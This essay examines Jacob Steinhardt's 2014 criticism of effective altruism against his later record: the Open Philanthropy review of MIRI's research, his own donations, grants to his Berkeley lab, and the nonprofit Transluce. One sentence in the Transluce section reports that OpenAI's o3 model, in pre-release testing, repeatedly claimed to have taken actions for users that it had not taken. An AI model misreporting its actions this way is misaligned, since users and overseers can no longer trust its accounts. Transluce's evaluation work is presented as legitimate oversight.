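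GiveWell's models later counted some of these effects. Its 2022 model attributed 34 per cent of the total benefit of bed nets to the extra income that children would earn later in life. The Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell’s numbers* criticised GiveWell for giving little justification for such a large share. Critics could at least dispute this figure, which they could not have done with an unstated intuition. Steinhardt was right that indirect effects are difficult to quantify, but wrong if he meant that numbers must leave them out.

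### Could "normal" altruists be doing more good?

Steinhardt concluded from the third charge that effective altruists might do less good than "normal" altruists and yet look better by effective altruists' own standards, because those standards omit the ways in which normal altruists might be ahead. He often worried about this.

Suppose an effective altruist does 10 units of good that a standard estimate would count and 2 that it would miss, while another altruist does 4 that it would count and 12 that it would miss. The second does more good, 16 units to 12, but the estimate shows the first ahead, 10 to 4. If effective altruists compare themselves with others only by such estimates, they will never discover the mistake. Steinhardt acknowledged that every school of thought has this problem but considered effective altruists especially vulnerable because their community was small and insular.

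The logic is sound, but it shows only that the standard estimate could rank the two altruists wrongly. If the second altruist's uncounted good were 3 units instead of 12, the first would be ahead by 12 to 7, and the standard estimate would still be 10 to 4. Judging which case is closer to the truth requires evidence about the uncounted good, and Steinhardt's only evidence was a few examples of organisations he admired.

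One of these was the Simons Foundation, which the mathematician James Simons founded with money he had made in finance. When a commenter asked for a typical example of normal altruism that did more good than earning to give, Steinhardt pointed out that the foundation helped to fund arXiv, a free online archive of scientific papers. The commenter agreed that this might well have done more good than giving the same money to the Against Malaria Foundation. But it was hardly a typical example, since the commenter had in mind something like a donation to a moderately effective charity for poor people at home.

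Steinhardt replied that this comparison was unfair because most donors do not think seriously about where their money goes. He wanted to compare effective altruists with other people who put in as much thought, especially those who devote their whole careers to a cause. He said it was "not clear" that effective altruists were doing better than those people. The commenter thought he had a good point but suggested toning down the essay's wording.

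This is a much weaker claim than the one in the essay. Effective altruists could do no more good than equally thoughtful outsiders and still do far more than the average donor. Steinhardt hoped that the movement would shift the average donor towards charities that are known to work. The arXiv example is also a success chosen with hindsight. Neither Steinhardt nor his critics attempted a fair test, which would average the results of thoughtful outsiders' projects, failures as well as successes, and compare that average with what effective altruists achieve.

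## How does the essay compare with his later work in AI safety?

After 2014, Steinhardt faced the kinds of decisions he had accused other effective altruists of making too quickly. He chose a career, evaluated other people's research for a large funder and gave away his own money. Any comparison between these decisions and the essay is an outsider's interpretation, not his own account of why he made them.

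Steinhardt left AI risk out of the essay, but he was already interested in it. In October 2013, about three months before the essay, he had discussed MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky, the AI researcher Dario Amodei and two of MIRI's leaders. MIRI (2016) lists the conversation among its public exchanges with GiveWell.

He also stayed in academia, which he had described as a neglected path. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Jacob Steinhardt* profile lists a Stanford doctorate, a research scientist job at OpenAI, a fellowship at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a Washington think tank) and his current associate professorship at Berkeley. The fellowship fits his complaint that effective altruists did not study global security. His academic career is weaker evidence that he followed his own advice to look beyond the obvious options, because he was already in academia when he gave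 it.

### The review of MIRI

By 2016 Steinhardt, Amodei, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). That year the four and two other researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda on preventing accidents in machine learning systems. Open Philanthropy also asked the four to help it assess MIRI.

Open Philanthropy found MIRI hard to judge because few people were clearly qualified to assess its work, which often fell outside established academic fields. It therefore reviewed five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best recent work. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to check. MIRI wanted general rules for doing this. For instance, someone who has not calculated the trillionth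 digit of pi might give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10 per cent.

Two of the four advisers reviewed each of the first four papers in detail. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result was still confidential and not yet written up, so MIRI presented it only to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

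The advisers thought one paper was technically impressive and disagreed about another, but found the work overall "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing AI risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

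Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. One reason for the grant was that Open Philanthropy's verdict might be wrong. Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also wanted more variety among the people working on AI risk, and it credited MIRI with explaining early, and in detail, why it might be hard to align AI with human values. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for that. A smaller reason was that MIRI's senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

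This process is close to what Steinhardt asked for in his second criticism, which was about confident claims based on too little background research. Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar came from a chain of guesses, whereas Open Philanthropy asked specialists to read the papers. It gave no figure for lives saved per dollar and admitted that it could have argued for giving any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It also gave weight to MIRI's record of inspiring and helping other researchers, which Steinhardt thought effective altruists undervalued.

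Steinhardt can take only part of the credit, because the judgments came mainly from Dewey, Karnofsky and their colleague Nick Beckstead. Open Philanthropy also removed the advisers' names from the reviews it published, so outsiders cannot tell how harsh Steinhardt's reviews were.

The advisers also had a stake in the question. Open Philanthropy was comparing MIRI's agenda with other research it might support, and all four advisers had just put their names to a different agenda that it was interested in funding. Open Philanthropy tried to limit a narrower conflict of interest by avoiding older papers that Christiano might have worked on with MIRI. The outside reviews are the best check on whether the advisers' stake biased them. MIRI called those reviews "generally negative" and thought the criticisms were reasonable, although it did not agree with all of them. So the advisers' doubts probably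 did not come only from a preference for their own approach.

### Was the verdict unfair?

In its defence, MIRI said that two of the papers had led directly to the fifth result, a theory of logical uncertainty called logical induction, which it considered more significant. It suggested that if the reviewers had not seen that the earlier papers were steps in the right direction, MIRI might have explained them badly, or their importance might have been hard to see from the papers alone.

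Cotton-Barratt (2016), a mathematician who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, objected more sharply. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, he called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair" because quick progress is much easier in an established field than when laying the foundations of a new one. Once a problem is stated the right way, he argued, the solution may not be technically hard, so a reviewer who looks mainly at the difficulty of the proofs will undervalue the work. He wrote that he would have been "ecstatic" if a bright student, left alone for one to three years, had produced what MIRI had.

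Cotton-Barratt names Steinhardt in a note added to the post, and Steinhardt replied in the comments. When one reader accused Open Philanthropy of measuring fundamental research by the number of papers, Steinhardt said this was "definitely not our process". He told Cotton-Barratt that he and some of the other reviewers cared a lot about theory-building, and quoted two of the outside reviews to show this.

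The first concerned a paper on how a reasoner's probabilities should change as it keeps thinking. MIRI's researchers had required, among other things, that the probabilities settle down along any sequence of statements in which each implies the next. The reviewer did not see why anyone should care about such sequences, and also complained that the paper ignored how much computing the method would need, which matters because the problem arises only for reasoners with limited computing power.

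The second reviewer, assessing a paper on learning from delayed feedback, doubted that its theorem meant what MIRI said it did. If a system predicts only one type of computation, the reviewer found it unclear why delays should matter in the long run. If it predicts several types, it needs information to tell them apart, and the paper provided none. Steinhardt argued that both reviewers were asking whether the definitions suited the problem, which a reviewer interested only in difficult proofs would have had no reason to ask.

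He added that people cannot judge definitions separately from the theory that can be built on them. He cited one of his own papers, on machine learning and security, as an example of definitions that had led to unexpectedly strong results, and acknowledged that doing so risked self-promotion.

Cotton-Barratt conceded that he "hadn't quite done my homework" and that the review had been significantly concerned with theory-building. A disagreement remained about how to treat work that its creators cannot explain well. He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, but thought Open Philanthropy had taken the more sceptical view that if MIRI could not clearly express the value of its work, the work might not have much value.

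Salamon, who sat on MIRI's board, argued more broadly in the same thread that AI safety had no settled methods yet. In such a field, she thought, even good research can take years to become clear to others. Funders are then likely to judge it badly, and researchers who try to please them may avoid the problems that matter most.

Steinhardt's critics defended MIRI on grounds that he had wanted effective altruists to take more seriously in 2014, when his third charge was that they undervalued the strength of the people involved because it is hard to measure. Cotton-Barratt relied partly on about three years of conversations with MIRI's researchers. They had repeatedly failed to get some ideas across to him and then succeeded more than a year later, which he took as evidence that they sometimes knew more than they could explain. Steinhardt wanted definitions and results that other specialists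 could examine. This doesn't contradict the essay, since he never wrote that trust in people should outweigh a close reading of their work. But in MIRI's case his second and third charges supported different conclusions, and he gave more weight to the second.

Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant to MIRI, of $3.75 million, in 2017. In February 2018 a commenter under Cotton-Barratt's post complained that Open Philanthropy had justified the grant very briefly, by citing one anonymous expert who thought the logical induction paper made MIRI's work highly promising. Open Philanthropy told the commenter that it did not have permission to share the expert's name or reasoning. The expert's opinion gives some support to MIRI's defence, but outsiders could not examine it, and Open Philanthropy gave much less public justification for this grant than for one less than a seventh as large.

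### Where he gave his own money

Around the end of 2016, Steinhardt explained on his blog how he would give away $10,000, his combined donations for two years. He put 30 per cent towards helping poor people now and 70 per cent towards improving "the overall trajectory of civilization". He thought the second goal was more pressing from a utilitarian point of view. But he also felt a particular obligation to people who are poor today, and did not think giving more to the second goal would meet it.

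| Recipient | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | $2,500 | Grants at GiveWell's discretion |
| GiveDirectly | $500 | Cash for poor households |
| Donor lottery | $4,000 | A chance to direct a larger sum |
| His own reserve | $2,000 | Small projects in computer science |
| Carnegie Endowment | $500 | Its joint centre with Tsinghua University in Beijing |
| Blue Ribbon Study Panel | $500 | Policy on biodefence |

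The last two gifts match the essay most closely. In 2014 he asked why so few effective altruists studied global security. He now wrote that they still put too little into international security, "both in terms of money and cognitive effort". His contribution was a tenth of his budget, and he did not yet know whether the Carnegie Endowment accepted such small donations.

Steinhardt expected GiveWell's recommendations for helping the global poor to be better than anything he could find. But he set aside $500 to spend differently, because he valued the exercise of thinking it through himself. One of his top candidates was IDinsight, an organisation that helps governments and charities use evidence. He thought it might be better than a GiveWell top charity, but then learned that GiveWell had already filled nearly all of IDinsight's funding gap that year.

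Steinhardt concluded that GiveWell was "incredibly thorough", more so than he had expected. He thought a motivated donor might still find a good opportunity a year before GiveWell did. But he had not managed this himself, although he was better placed than most because he knew GiveWell's staff and had talked at length with a student of the development economist Pascaline Dupas. This supports the commenter who told him in 2014 that donors could sensibly leave the research to GiveWell.

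Steinhardt also admitted that he should probably have done "substantially more online research". He had relied mostly on conversations, which he enjoyed more and which suited his way of thinking. In the essay he had said that effective altruists could seem to choose speculation over research because speculation was easier and more fun. He had felt the same temptation, although talking to specialists is better than speculating.

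Steinhardt gave the $500 to GiveDirectly, which was already one of the movement's three most popular charities in the 2014 survey. GiveWell had recommended giving GiveDirectly nothing that year, and he had "a strong intuition" that this was the wrong amount. He acknowledged that the choice went against the spirit of the exercise. He had looked beyond the "tried and true" options and found a promising small research group, but he couldn't offer it money because of a conflict of interest. He ruled out the Centre for Effective Altruism partly because it felt too insular, a worry he had also expressed about the movement in 2014. He planned to look at it again after two people who read his draft encouraged him to.

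His largest gift, $4,000 to a donor lottery, is harder to reconcile with the essay. In a donor lottery, people pool their money and a random draw decides who chooses where all of it goes. *Donor lottery details* lists Steinhardt's chance of winning as 9 per cent, which implies a pot of about $45,000. He would direct either the whole pot or nothing, but on average he would still direct $4,000. Asked why he had entered, he referred to the reasons in *Donor lotteries*. The main argument for such lotteries is that the winner has enough money to give to make careful research worthwhile, while someone with a few thousand dollars may not.

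In 2014 Steinhardt had heard effective altruists say that background reading would take too much time for the value it provided, and he called this "a poor excuse". Almost three years later he put 40 per cent of his money into a donor lottery, which makes sense largely because the reading sometimes does take too much time for its value. The lottery is still better than guessing, because it gives the winner a strong reason to do the reading.

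The $2,000 reserve was the most original part of his plan and fits the essay best. He understood computer science research better than most effective altruists and could support projects too small for Open Philanthropy to consider. He hoped others would copy him if it worked. The idea came from Cotton-Barratt, whom he had just been arguing with about MIRI.

### Grants to his laboratory

Three years later, in December 2019, Open Philanthropy, which Steinhardt had advised, recommended a grant of $1,111,000 over three years for research he led at Berkeley, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. The grant was to pay students to work on topics such as making machine learning systems robust and teaching them human values. Open Philanthropy names Dewey, who had worked with Steinhardt on the MIRI review, as the grant's investigator.

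Open Philanthropy also gave Steinhardt $100,000 to help run his laboratory, probably in March 2022, since a later grant page mentions support in that month. The largest grant, in May 2025, was $2,587,634 over three years for computing power, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. The three grants total about $3.8 million.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Forecasting Benchmark*, a further $100,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute to work with Steinhardt's laboratory on a test of how well language models predict events. Such a test bears on his complaint about overconfidence, because a forecaster who is too sure of a wrong answer loses points.

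### Transluce

In October 2024 Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, an AI researcher from MIT, launched Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems. In its founding letter, Transluce argued that AI companies cannot be the main judges of their own systems' safety because they have a commercial interest in the outcome. It planned to release its tools openly so that others could check and improve them.

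Steinhardt asked in 2014 who would be "the next GiveWell". Transluce resembles GiveWell in that it is an independent evaluator that publishes its methods, though it examines AI systems rather than charities. Co-founding Transluce is also the clearest case of Steinhardt taking the kind of uncertain path he had recommended. He was already an established professor, so it was less risky for him than it would be for a new graduate.

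Some of Transluce's work also reflects his third charge, about relying on too few quantitative tools. Its program Docent helps people examine records of what AI agents did, whereas a benchmark score might show only how often they succeeded. When Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release, it found that the model persistently claimed to have taken actions for users that it had not taken. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, recommended Transluce to donors partly because he wanted more qualitative analysis of such records. Steinhardt has not given up quantitative tools, though. He helped create MMLU, a multiple-choice test that became one of the most common measures of what language models can do.

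Transluce is less careful when it raises money. Its fundraising page says that Steinhardt "wrote" "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and calls it the field's "foundational research roadmap", but he was one of six authors, and MIRI was already pursuing its own research agenda. Transluce is more modest about results on the same page, where it said it thought it was most likely to fail by being moderately successful without making enough difference.

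Around the end of 2025, Transluce was trying to raise $11 million for the year, including $2 million through the crowdfunding site Manifund, and was earning about 20 per cent of its funding itself. In June 2026 Manifund's *Jacob Steinhardt* page showed a balance of $40,250 from five donations, though Transluce had always planned to raise most of the money elsewhere. Transluce's *Our Purpose* thanks several philanthropists and foundations but names only Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, so it does not show how much, if anything, effective altruist funders have contributed.

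### Did the funding compromise him?

On a favourable reading of his record, Steinhardt did much of what he had urged others to do. He did research, helped set out problems for a young field, looked for neglected places to donate and started an organisation. He also sometimes fell short of his own standards and acknowledged it.

Steinhardt became an adviser to the movement's largest AI safety funder and later received millions of dollars from it for his laboratory. Someone in that position has reasons to be gentle in public, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether he agrees with the movement or is holding back criticism. The grants are also poor evidence that his approach was right, since they came from people who already shared many of his views about AI. Penn Engineering's *Schmidt Sciences to Award $12 Million to Advance Research on Beneficial AI* lists him among the early career fellows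 of Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme. That recognition is more independent, but it was for his research, not his opinions about effective altruism.

Most of this suspicion does not apply to the essay itself, because Steinhardt posted it almost six years before the first large grant to his laboratory. His later praise of GiveWell deserves more caution, because he was then advising Open Philanthropy, which the staff of GiveWell and Good Ventures ran together. However, he said that he knew people at GiveWell, and he gave a specific reason for his praise by citing the grant to IDinsight, which readers could look up.

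He has also continued to criticise organisations close to the movement. When former MIRI staff and others described on LessWrong how a senior figure there had treated colleagues, he wrote that MIRI should probably do "a serious re-think of its organizational culture" and suggested how it could set limits on such behaviour. MIRI was not funding his research, so this criticism doesn't show how freely he would criticise an organisation that was.
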